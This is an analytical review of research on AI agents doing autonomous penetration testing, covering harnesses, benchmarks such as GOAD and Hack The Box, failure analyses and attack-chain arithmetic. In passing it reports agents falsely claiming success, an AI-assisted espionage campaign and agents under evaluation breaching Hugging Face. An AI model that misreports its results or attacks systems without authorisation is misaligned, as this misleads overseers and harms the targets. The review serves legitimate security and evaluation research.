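# Fully autonomous penetration testing in complex environments: what limits it and what would show the limits easing

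## What a penetration test demands and what full autonomy would mean

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into an organisation's computer systems, ending in a report of weaknesses and fixes. According to *Penetration testing*, the UK government's official definition of the skill, the purpose is assurance. An organisation learns how far it can trust a system by having someone try to breach it with an adversary's tools. Firms buy such tests partly to comply with rules on card payments and on the resilience of financial companies. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) put the price of one comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000 and report that testers fit about 71% of projects into a single week, so the results describe the client's systems only as they were that week.

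Cost and a shortage of skilled testers explain much of the interest in handing penetration testing to AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly runs tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found two papers on the subject from 2023 and 37 from 2025. It remains disputed whether an agent can do the whole job unattended on a large network that people are using and defending. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as the job.

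### From the scope to the report

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, divides penetration testing into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, before anyone touches the target, the client and the testers agree on the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the client authorises, and the client's management approves it. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which covers companies in the CHECK testing scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), requires the people who own the risk to attend a scoping meeting with technical staff who know where the organisation's estate ends. A senior tester must work out which tests would give a full picture. If the client asks for a test that would not help it understand its weaknesses, the testers must explain this,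 suggest an alternative, and record their advice and the client's decision in the report.

Discovery comes next. The testers identify machines and services, gather information about the organisation and its staff, and compare what they find with known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. NIST notes that many exploits don't give testers the highest level of access but do reveal more about the network, so testers keep returning to discovery. A tester who has gained a foothold (access to some point inside the network) explores from there and seeks greater privileges on that machine. The tester then uses whatever turns up, perhaps a stored password, to reach the next machine, which is called lateral movement. A sequence in which each step depends on earlier ones is an attack chain. Most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses that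 can be linked in this way, because together they give more access than any single weakness would.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting pattern as a broad search followed by deep pursuit of promising paths, with the tester deciding throughout which paths to drop.

The starting position of a penetration test varies. In an outsider test, the testers may receive only a range of addresses. In an insider test, they start behind the firewall, typically with an ordinary employee's access. Practitioners call a test that starts from a foothold an assumed-breach test. The starting position affects how research results should be read, because an agent that starts inside has skipped a stage at which a real attacker or tester might have failed.

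Testers report throughout the test, in logs and interim messages, and finish with a document that lists the weaknesses, rates their risk and advises on repairs. The NCSC wants a summary that non-technical readers can follow and a structure that lets the client plan the repairs.

### What the client needs besides a break-in

A penetration tester who finds one way in and stops has done a fraction of the work, even though an intruder needs only one. CHECK companies must test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the scope, and must test each agreed threat against each major component of the system. If the client puts a critical machine off limits, the testers must still look for another way to assess it, such as comparing its software version and patches with published weaknesses. An agent could therefore take over an entire network in an hour by the first route it tried and still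 have delivered a poor penetration test.

The findings also have to be true. A vulnerability scanner, which is ordinary automated software of a kind decades older than language models, lists weaknesses that might exist. According to NIST, a penetration tester exploits a weakness to prove that it exists. A valid finding is one that a reviewer confirms to be real. False positives, which are reported weaknesses that don't exist or don't matter, take up time that staff would otherwise spend on repairs.

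A penetration test also demands restraint. Testers launch real attacks on real systems, and NIST warns that even experienced people can reduce the risk of damage but never remove it. The NCSC forbids deliberate damage and requires reasonable efforts to minimise accidental damage. Testers and client must stay in contact so that both know which tests are under way. Sensitive data must stay on the client's network unless it is needed for the report, and afterwards the testers must remove what they left behind, as far as they can. A named team leader is responsible for all of this and must be reachable throughout. Current CHECK rules admit only registered people to a test team, so a CHECK test with no human in it is impossible under those rules, however good the software becomes.

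Most research on AI agents measures the attack phase and little else. This is understandable, since coverage and restraint are harder to measure than the number of machines captured.

### The agent's loop and three degrees of autonomy

A language model produces only text, so to act on a network it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure. The harness supplies the model with its instructions and the information gathered so far. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the goal has been reached or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

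Sources disagree about how much the harness contributes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects harnesses to become what mainly distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, because a harness lets a model link the stages of an attack without a person in between. But a more elaborate harness does not always perform better. Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration-testing harnesses on a common set of challenges, using two commercial coding agents with minimal instructions as a baseline. Both coding agents outscored most of the specialised harnesses.

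The arrangement between the agent and the people around it can take three forms.

In the first, the model is an adviser. The early versions of PentestGPT, a research system from 2023 and 2024, worked this way. The model reasoned about strategy and tracked progress, while, according to He and colleagues, a human operator executed the commands and relayed the results. The human could refuse any suggestion by not acting on it.

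In the second, the agent acts and a human approves or corrects its actions. Testers, criminals and spies all use this arrangement. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which its own models did much of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the automated share at 80–90% of the effort, with people intervening only at critical decision points. A percentage of effort is a poor measure of autonomy, because the few decisions left to humans were presumably the ones the operation depended on.

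In the third, the agent is unattended. "Fully autonomous" here means that it works from the instruction to the final report with no human choosing, correcting or approving steps. A person still sets the scope beforehand and reads the report afterwards, and automatic checks are allowed if no human operates them. This is a severe demand because small errors that a supervisor would catch in seconds go uncorrected. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 harnesses at least once reported a success that had not happened, having mistaken other text for the string they were supposed to find. An unattended agent that makes this mistake on a client's network may stop early and report a false result.

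### What makes an environment complex

A network's complexity depends on how varied its machines are, not only on how many there are. Five hundred identical laptops may be easier to test than a dozen machines of different ages and makers, because variety increases both what a tester needs to know and how many places are worth checking.

The connections between machines matter at least as much. Large organisations run identity systems, which are central directories that record who may log in where and with what permissions. Windows networks usually use Microsoft's Active Directory. An account with harmless rights on one server may belong to a group that controls another, and inspecting either server alone would miss this weakness. Cloud services extend the problem beyond the organisation's own systems. He and colleagues note that when services from several providers rely on one another's permissions,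 the combined system can contain routes to greater privilege that no single service has on its own.

Users and active defenders also make penetration testing harder. Users log in, change passwords, and suffer if a test takes down a service they need. Defenders, whether human or AI, watch the network and respond, and may plant decoys. The network therefore changes while the agent is still working out its state, and some of what the agent sees may be meant to deceive it.

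Finally, a complex environment has no known single route to the goal, and possibly no route at all. In discussing benchmarks, Deng and colleagues note that puzzle designers guarantee a solution, whereas real systems may have no exploitable weakness, or may reveal one only after wide exploration. A contestant stuck on a puzzle can keep going, knowing that an answer exists, but a tester stuck on a well-maintained server can't tell whether more searching is worthwhile and has to decide when they have searched enough to report finding nothing.

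### From puzzles to live networks

Researchers test agents in settings that range from artificial to real. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string. These tasks vary widely in difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 high-school-level competition but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

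The next kind of task is a single vulnerable machine, published by a training platform such as Hack The Box, which the tester must take from first contact to full control. Older machines have public walkthroughs that a model may have read in training, so newly released ones are a better test. Deng and colleagues entered their agent, PentestGPT v2, in a Hack The Box season from May to August 2025, when no solutions were available. It gained full control of 10 of the 13 machines, including all eight in the two easier grades but neither of the two in the hardest, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants.

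GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is a practice network of five Windows machines under several linked directories. An agent has to use what it learns on one machine to attack the next. Deng and colleagues consider GOAD the closest to a real company network of the benchmarks then available, though it leaves out time pressure and the manipulation of staff. They ran one agent on all three kinds of target, so their results give a rough sense of how much the targets differ in difficulty.

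| Setting, with GPT-5.2 as the model | Typical depth | Median model calls | Median time | Median cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 web puzzles released by the company XBOW | 1–3 steps | 12 | 3.2 minutes | $0.18 | 85% solved |
| 13 single machines | 9–22 subtasks | 87 | 42 minutes | $4.20 | 12 taken over |
| GOAD, five machines | 5–10 chained steps | 234 | 186 minutes | $28.50 | 4 taken over |

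The agent was further from finishing than four machines out of five suggests, because the fifth was the server at the top of the directory structure, the one an attacker would most want. Comparing $28.50 with a human tester's fee also overstates the savings, because the $28.50 paid only for an attack on a small laboratory network, without the scoping, coverage or client contact described above.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines on which attacks can run safely. GOAD is a small one, but the term usually refers to larger networks, some of which require many dependent steps and some of which have defenders. By December 2026 two models had broken into the hardest range of the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in every completed run. But a range's designers have usually planted a route for the attacker to find.

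Live networks are the last setting and the only one where a mistake can harm somebody. Evidence is also hardest to get there because commercial testers keep their reports confidential. After reviewing 81 papers, He and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag settings tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world. Part of the problem is that scoring only by success or failure cannot distinguish an agent that reasons well from one that has adapted to the benchmark.

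### Distant, or already here?

In February 2026 Deng and colleagues wrote that "fully autonomous penetration testing remains distant", even though their own agent had just doubled the best previous result on GOAD. The obstacles they had in mind were undocumented kinds of weakness, defenders who set traps, and engagements that last for weeks. They traced many of the failures they studied to agents' inability to judge how hard a path would be.

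The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the same month, states that AI systems are automating more parts of cyberattacks "but cannot yet execute them autonomously", and that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported". The first statement is about what general-purpose systems could do at the time, and the second is about the public record. Neither declares autonomous attacks impossible, though the report is often quoted as having done so. The reasons it gives for the inability are that agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation, and could not recover from simple errors without human help.

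XBOW, the company behind the web puzzles, disagreed within weeks. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (2026), Albert Ziegler claims that XBOW's agents run fully autonomous penetration tests on production systems every day. XBOW sells those tests, and the article closes by inviting the reader to start one, so the evidence needs close scrutiny. It shouldn't be dismissed on those grounds, though, because few others have as much experience of agents on live targets.

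Ziegler mainly argues that XBOW's design avoids the limit on the length of task that AI can handle. The Safety Report expected that limit to rise over several years, from about half an hour of expert work to several days. XBOW instead divides an assessment into hundreds of small tasks. Thousands of short-lived agents each pursue one narrow aim, a coordinator directs them, and conventional software checks the results. If one agent reaches a dead end, another starts afresh. Ziegler presents this as a difference between general-purpose AI and purpose-built systems, which is a little misleading. XBOW's harness is purpose-built, but its agents run on general-purpose models and, by his own account, their performance more than doubled when the company adopted GPT-5.

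Whether the approach extends to whole networks depends on whether the work can be divided among agents. A web application has many pages and functions that separate agents can examine in parallel. On a company network, a password found on the third machine may be needed to reach the ninth, and a new agent will not have it unless the coordinator identifies it as important and passes it on. Ziegler's most striking example, a chain of 48 steps that turned a minor flaw into the ability to read a file, does not settle this because it did not involve moving through a network.

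The two sides also use "autonomous" differently. Ziegler concedes that the Safety Report uses it for the full course of an attack, from first access through movement between machines to the theft of data, and that XBOW works in "a scoped pentesting context". His headline number counts weaknesses submitted over two years through HackerOne, a platform where companies accept reports of flaws from outsiders. It does not show how many complete tests the agents carried out or what they missed. Ziegler writes that no human was in the loop "for any of it", but also that humans reviewed the HackerOne findings for compliance before submission. Both statements can be true under his definition, which covers discovery and exploitation. The stricter definition covers everything from instruction to final report, so the review counts as human approval and those submissions fall just short of full autonomy.

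So Ziegler may well be right that agents find and prove weaknesses in live web applications without help, and Deng and colleagues may well be right that nobody had shown an unattended test of a large, defended network. The Safety Report's remark about the public record has held up least well. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that agents can get into a real company's systems, but it is no evidence that they can conduct a penetration test, which requires the company's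 permission before it starts.

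## Choosing a route, remembering findings and abandoning dead ends

After every result, an agent attacking a network, with or without permission, must decide whether to explore further, pursue a lead it already has, or give that lead up. Any of these choices can be wrong. Exploration may never lead to an attack, the most promising lead may be a password nobody will guess, and a lead that failed three times may have needed a fourth attempt. Human testers decide largely by feel. For example, they usually move on from a service after five failed exploits but keep trying one they have confirmed is running a vulnerable version.

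A poor choice of route wastes time and tokens, and it also fills the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. A long scan report that led nowhere stays in the window alongside a password the agent needs. Deng and colleagues measured the effect on three older models by putting varying amounts of realistic clutter before 50 penetration-testing instructions. The models followed 94% of the instructions correctly when the window was 40% full, 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. A dead end therefore wastes steps and also makes the agent reason less well about the next lead. Running out of tokens can also end an attack early. On GOAD, the five-machine practice network, PentestGPT v2 worked out how to take the last server but ran out of tokens before it could do so.

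The original PentestGPT, published in 2024, tried to keep track of a session with a "task tree", a plain-text outline of completed tasks, findings and tasks still to do. One model session maintained the tree, another turned the next task into commands, and a third condensed the output. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), the tree helped PentestGPT beat plain language models on 13 practice machines, but losing track of the session was still the most frequent cause of failed trials. Later evidence makes it less obvious that agents need better memories, which was the natural conclusion from these failures.

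### What went wrong in 200 failed runs

Deng and colleagues began with 28 systems from 2023 to 2025. Only ten met their criteria, since most of the others did not attack anything or lacked published details. They ran five of the ten on web puzzles, single machines and GOAD, using four models, and collected 200 logs of failed attempts, 40 from each system. Two researchers classified the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

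In 42% of the failures, the agent had a sound idea but could not carry it out because it lacked a tool, got a command's syntax wrong, misread the output or did not know enough about the software it was attacking. In the other 58%, the agent had already used the relevant tools successfully earlier in the run, but failed at planning or record-keeping. In 18% of all failures, it forgot something it had found, such as a password it later needed to log in. In 16%, it committed to one path before looking around properly. In 12%, it kept gathering information without ever attacking. In the last 12%, it completed separate stages but could not join them into a chain.

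The mix of failures changes with the length of the task. Missing tools and knowledge accounted for 68% of failures on the short web puzzles, while problems with planning and record-keeping accounted for 79% on GOAD, where the attack chains are longer. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the puzzles are web applications and GOAD is a Windows network. But across all the failures, planning and record-keeping problems also dominated once a task needed more than five steps.

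Deng and colleagues tested half of this account directly. They gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked, and its score on the web puzzles rose from 27% to 38%, so patient engineering does fix tool failures. The other half depends more on how the researchers interpreted the logs. An agent may spend forty steps on the wrong path because it plans badly or because it doesn't know that a better path exists. The log will look much the same in both cases, so some of the 58% may be due to gaps in knowledge.

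### Estimating how hard a path will be

Deng and colleagues attribute the planning failures to agents being unable to tell whether a path needs three steps or thirty. PentestGPT v2 tries to give the agent this ability. As the agent works, the system estimates how many steps remain on each path, how strong the evidence for it is, and how often attempts on it have succeeded. It also estimates how full the context window is. A password that has already worked counts as stronger evidence than a guess based on a software version. If a path looks difficult, the agent gathers more information before attacking. If the path still looks difficult after repeated failures, the agent drops it, but may return to it after finding a password elsewhere.

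Models were poor at the first of these estimates, the number of steps remaining. In a pilot study of 50 logs, they were off by an average of 4.2 steps on chains only five to ten steps long. They were much better at comparing the lengths of two paths, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between the estimated and true order (1 would be a perfect match). The system therefore uses the estimates only to compare paths.

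Deng and colleagues' headline result is that difficulty estimates cut the planning failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the rate of tool failures unchanged. But the 58% is a share of failures, and planning and tool failures are the only two categories, so one share can't fall unless the other rises. The figures make sense if both are percentages of the original number of failures. In that case, of every 100 runs that originally failed, 58 failed through bad planning, and 31 of those no longer did with difficulty estimates. They give the figures in their introduction without saying what they are percentages of, and none of their results tables includes the experiment.

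They do report in full what happened when they built the agent up one part at a time, with GPT-5.2 as the model throughout.

| Version of the agent | Web puzzles solved | Single machines taken, of 13 | GOAD machines taken, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus a tool library and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus search guided by difficulty | 77% | 11 | 3 |
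| Plus a memory kept outside the conversation | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools raised the score on the puzzles by 14 points but gained nothing on GOAD, as one would expect if planning limits agents on longer chains. Each part that did help on GOAD added only one machine, and the test used a single small network. The full agent compromised the same four machines in all three trials, so the total is probably not due to luck. But the parts were added in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what the memory would have achieved without the guided search added before it.

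As intended, PentestGPT v2 changed course sooner on the single machines, following a path for 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It also explored more than twice as many paths and made 2.6 successful changes of course per machine, compared with 0.4. On a machine called Falafel, the original system obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them, by which point its context had deteriorated too far for it to change course. PentestGPT v2 stopped trying to crack them after repeated failures and found a flaw in the login check.

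PlayerTwo, the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT v2 never took over, shows the drawback of giving up on a path early. The way in was through a game server with its own undocumented protocol. The agent identified the right service, failed three times to make progress with it, and dropped it, as designed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a path can look hopeless because it is wrong or because nobody has written about it, and that their estimates cannot distinguish the two. Giving up sooner helps when there is a better route elsewhere, but PlayerTwo had none. An unattended agent that made the same mistake for a client could leave the most important weakness out of its report.

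### Do agents fail because they forget?

Lovelace and colleagues tested the memory explanation by adding a record of past findings to two systems. One was the older design of PentestGPT, using the openly available model Kimi K2.5. In that design, a person runs the commands but makes no decisions. The other was the current autonomous PentestGPT, using Claude Opus 4.8. In the autonomous system, a supervising model chooses a task, a second model carries it out, and ordinary software stores the results in a database. The database keeps every result, but the supervisor receives only the recent ones at each step, so an early discovery can be missing from what it receives. The added record listed the parts of the target that the agent had already examined, and the planner could use it before choosing its next task.

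Neither system did better with the record. The autonomous one compromised all three practice machines in every trial, with and without it. On the machine called Bob, it needed an average of 9.0 decisions with the record and 9.3 without. On another, Tr0ll, it needed 6.3 with the record and 9.0 without, but with three trials each, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The record should have stopped the agent from repeating tasks, but the agent never repeated a task with the same objective in either condition, so there was no repetition to prevent.

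That makes the experiment a weak test of forgetting, as Lovelace and colleagues point out for the autonomous system, because an agent that already succeeds every time has no room to improve. The test is also weak for the older system, which received the record only on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable machine that it always solved anyway, and never on the two machines where it had got stuck. The experiment does establish that using memory takes time and turns. The older system's reasoning time per cycle nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds. In an early version of the autonomous setup, the model that carried out the tasks could also consult the notes, and on one task it spent so many turns reading them that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine.

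The runs that stalled are better evidence about why agents fail, though there are very few of them. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three from the older system. On Bob, the agent got in, then spent about six cycles on variations of one method for gaining greater privileges, without finding the passwords that would have taken it further. In the first run on Tr0ll, it found a folder whose name was the password, tried the folder's decoy contents instead, and then spent about ten cycles guessing. In the second run on Tr0ll, it kept redoing earlier analysis as if for the first time for roughly two-thirds of the run. It then recovered a web address, mistook it for a location in a program's memory, and was still examining the program when the run ended. Only this last run showed real forgetting, but in all three the agent had evidence available of a way forward and never formed a plan from it.

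A longer target produced a similar result with a much stronger model. The same team ran the autonomous system three times with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine, with the extra record switched off. Each run used all 60 of its allowed decisions. In each, the supervisor chose 24 to 26 tasks to list what was on the target and 27 to 32 to test it. Two runs included no exploit attempts, and the third included four, none of which gave access. The supervisor kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller pieces, but it did not repeat itself, and each return to them followed new evidence. A larger budget might therefore have changed the result, but the pattern is hard to attribute to poor memory.

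*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its system, Intentest, stores each verified fact permanently in a graph, and every plan to explore further must be linked to the facts that justify it. The researchers compared Intentest with five other systems on web puzzles from real competitions, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in all six. Intentest solved 88% of the puzzles, and the next best system, VulnBot, a team of agents that share notes in plain text, solved 44%. On the hard puzzles, the scores were 75% and 25%. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 34 puzzles.

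Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. The simplest is that there was more room for improvement in the Intentest study, since the systems Intentest was compared with failed most of the time. Lovelace and colleagues also switched a single feature on and off inside the same system, whereas Intentest and VulnBot differ in their tools, scheduling and division of work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could not test the graph's contribution by removing it, because the rest of Intentest is built on it. They could remove a component that suggests next moves from past attack reports. Without it, Intentest solved exactly the same puzzles but took an average of 11 rounds instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hard ones. They infer that the graph determines what the system can solve, but the scheduler also stayed in place and might equally be responsible.

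The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, is flawed because Claude Code may have failed some of the hard puzzles by giving up too readily. It solved none of them and stopped after an average of 20.5 of the 40 rounds allowed. It had been told that not every challenge had an answer and that it could report failure after a thorough effort.

Intentest's graph records findings and also requires each plan to start from them, so the model has to use them. A model can ignore a simple list of past findings, as happened in the stalled runs on Bob and Tr0ll. If the problem is that agents don't act on evidence they already have, Intentest's gains are compatible with the extra record's failure to help.

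Wang, Zhang and colleagues found failures of both memory and judgement in VulnBot's logs. The memory failures included mistaking its own machine for the target and searching it, and repeating stages it had finished. The judgement failures included reporting success after working out an attack but not carrying it out, and running the same preset scans whatever the target was. Forgetting is common in systems that rely on a long conversation or unstructured notes. It seems to matter much less once ordinary software stores the findings, and then the agent's choices become the main difficulty.

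### Taking the planning away from the model

If a language model plans badly, another program can plan for it. CheckMate, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, does this with classical planning, in which a programmer lists each available action with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A search program then works out which actions are possible now and which sequences lead to the goal. The standard method assumes that the outcome of every action is certain in advance, but the result of scanning an unfamiliar server can't be known beforehand. CheckMate therefore carries out the action first and has a language model translate the output into facts for the planner. The model still picks from the list of possible actions, but it no longer has to remember what it has done or work out what each discovery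 makes possible.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 vulnerable applications from a public collection. It gained interactive access in 88% of its attempts, a success rate over 20% higher than that of an unmodified Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate took 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68 on average, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. When the team ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on only 75% of the tasks.

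One example shows where the savings came from. CheckMate needed three steps against an old version of a messaging server, while Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code abandoned its first scan over a permission error that it could have fixed, wrote its own scanning scripts, and moved back and forth between half-finished attacks. It found out which version of the server was running but never connected this with the most suitable known weakness. The same failure occurred in the stalled runs on Bob and Tr0ll, though Claude Code is a stronger agent than the one used there.

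CheckMate's advantage may not come from planning alone, because it also had a library of ready-made actions for specialised security tools. Wang, Shi and colleagues had noticed that Claude Code tended to write its own scripts instead of using such tools. They partly addressed this by giving Claude Code a searchable database of the tools and, in a separate test, a structured planning file to keep up to date. Either addition could make the agent more efficient, but CheckMate remained the fastest and cheapest. Every version got into the targets at least once, so in that comparison the planner lowered cost and improved reliability but did not extend what the agent could reach. Each target was a single application with no network behind it. A planner of this kind can also choose only among actions that somebody has described to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect such planners to get stuck when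 a target runs something nobody anticipated, as happened to PentestGPT v2 on PlayerTwo.

### How well models choose the next weakness

An overall success rate does not show where an attack went wrong. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into stages and compares nine models with human experts on each. Its 346 tasks cover 12 web scenarios, most of them modelled on real incidents. At each stage, the model receives the experts' answer from the previous stage, so earlier mistakes do not carry over.

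Of all the stages, the models scored lowest on choosing which weakness to attack next, with an average of 0.25. A score of 1 means that a model ranked the candidates as the experts did and agreed on the best ones. Sorting the weaknesses by their published severity scores, without a language model, achieved 0.245. The experts agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the low scores are not due to ambiguity in the task. Yang and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models rated each weakness separately and ignored the order in which an attacker would need them. In one scenario, GPT-4o overlooked that an attacker had to log in as an administrator before reaching a more powerful flaw.

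Telling the models the goal of the current step doubled the average score to 0.50, though that hint contains much of the answer. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average only to 0.31, but the stronger reasoners gained far more than the average. DeepSeek-R1 rose by 0.23 to 0.55 and Claude 3.7 by 0.20 to 0.48, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's score barely changed.

Yang and colleagues then tested how much GPT-4o would gain from better choices. They ran it through a fixed sequence of stages and replaced its answers with the experts' answers, one stage after another. It succeeded in 31% of runs unaided, 50% with the experts' list of possible weaknesses, 53% when the experts also selected the weaknesses that applied to the target, and 67% when they also chose what to attack next. Yang and colleagues call the choice of attack a major bottleneck, and the 14-point gain supports them, but the list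 of possible weaknesses produced a larger gain of 19 points. A third of the runs failed even with expert answers at all three stages, because the model could not write a working exploit. Planning was therefore one of several limits for these models, and not clearly the largest.

*PentestEval* shares four authors with the February 2026 analysis by Deng and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. The models it tested are also old. Claude 3.7, among the strongest, was several generations behind by the end of 2026, so the scores are better evidence of which stages are difficult than of how difficult they still are.

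### Whether better models remove the problem

Deng and colleagues argue that better models alone do not remove planning failures, because these failures stem from the structure of penetration testing. They point out that many features of older agents only made up for the weaknesses of older models. For instance, splitting the work among several agents helped models that could not follow long instructions. The differences between these systems shrank as models improved, but even with the best models of early 2026, none of the older general-purpose systems compromised more than two of GOAD's five machines. PentestGPT v2 compromised three or four with the same models.

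The researchers' tables also contain evidence that a better model can improve results without a better harness. PentestAgent, one of the older systems, solved 34% of the web puzzles and took no machines on GOAD with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, where the model thinks for longer before acting, it solved 61% and took two machines, without any new planning mechanism. Extended reasoning also gave PentestGPT v2 its fourth machine on GOAD with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same gain that guided search or separate memory provided. Longer reasoning seems to replace some of what the harness was built to do. The breakdown of the 200 failures pools the models together, so it cannot show whether the stronger ones already made fewer planning mistakes. The researchers concede that future models may solve problems they currently class as hard.

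In June 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues published a larger comparison of models, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They built 300 target servers, each with one vulnerable service among others that had no known weakness. An agent that could not abandon dead ends would waste its effort on these distractors. The agents received the server's address and a few standard tools, but no guidance on how to proceed. Each of 19 models had three attempts per server and needed to succeed only once.

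The models' success rates ranged from about 11% to 69%, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top, and correlated closely with their scores on a general test of ability (0.89 with one secure service and 0.83 with three). Every model used the same harness, so it cannot account for the differences. Increasing the number of secure services from one to three as distractors lowered average success only slightly, from roughly 39% to 36%, a relative drop that Luo and colleagues put at about 7.3%. From the failed runs, they concluded that the strongest models were held back mainly by their tools and how they used them, not by their reasoning.

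This is good evidence that better models choose better among a handful of options, but weaker evidence about planning in general. There were only four services to work through, they did not depend on one another, and the run ended as soon as the agent had access to the one machine. The finding about tools is also consistent with Deng and colleagues' account, which would predict that tool failures dominate on tasks this short.

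The strongest evidence that agents do not regularly lose their findings or commit to the wrong path comes from longer attacks. In the study by Lovelace and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 14 steps of the Bob and Tr0ll attacks in every counted run, while Kimi K2.5 had stalled about halfway. However, the two models ran in different harnesses, and both target machines have public walkthroughs that the models may have seen in training. The repeated success of two models on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range is stronger evidence, because an agent with either weakness would be unlikely to finish a range like that every time.

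In the three runs on Enigma, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 tested and subdivided until its budget ran out. That failure cannot be attributed to the model alone, because the harness let the supervisor add only one task at a time and showed it only part of what the system knew. Either restriction might encourage small, cautious steps. To separate the two causes, Lovelace and colleagues propose running several models through one unchanged harness on a target with no published solution, and repeating Enigma with the memory record switched on. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports only a weaker form of Deng and colleagues' claim. Better models clearly make fewer planning failures, and a good harness still makes the same model cheaper to run and more consistent, but planning failures persist on some long targets.

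## Completing long chains of steps across many machines

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail to take over a large network, because the attack may need dozens of steps in a row and the agent can fail at any of them. Suppose an attack has n steps, the agent completes each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the chain is then p^n. Over 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes about 19% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes about 72%.

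The same calculation in reverse gives the success rate per step. An overall success rate of 30% over 32 steps implies about 96.3% per step, and 60% implies about 98.4%. To complete twice as many attacks, the agent therefore has to cut its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, a change that would be easy to miss if someone tested the steps one at a time. To finish 95% of its attempts, it would need to succeed at 99.8% of the steps.

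### An early baseline on five machines

Agents in early 2025 fell far short of such figures. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) ran an agent called cochise against GOAD, the five-machine Windows practice network. OpenAI's o1 model maintained the plan and chose the tasks, and GPT-4o turned each task into commands. In this assumed-breach test, the agent also received a list of likely user names. Happe and Cito repeated the two-hour runs until two in a row produced nothing new, which took six runs in total.

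The agent took over at least one user account in every run, with an average of 1.8 per run and five different accounts across the six runs. Testers in an assumed-breach test usually aim to become administrator of the whole directory, so one or two accounts are a start. The agent also ended the average run with 6.5 promising leads that it had noted but not followed up. Happe and Cito infer that longer runs would have been worthwhile. That is plausible, but spending more within the two hours did not obviously help. The agent took over one account in each of the two most expensive runs, which cost about $33 and $36, and three in a run that cost $18.

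On average, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. It still captured accounts, in runs that averaged roughly 200 commands, because most tools returned an error message and the agent could correct the command. If every invalid command had ended the attempt, the agent would have issued ten valid commands in a row about once in a hundred tries. Some mistakes were harder to recover from. For example, a tool might accept a wrong value and then report what looked like a network fault, which could mislead the agent about the cause.

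The agent also missed connections between its findings. It came across a message between two employees that hinted at a password, and it recognised both names. But it did not match the names to the user accounts it had already listed, and it never tried the suggested password.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built longer tests. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

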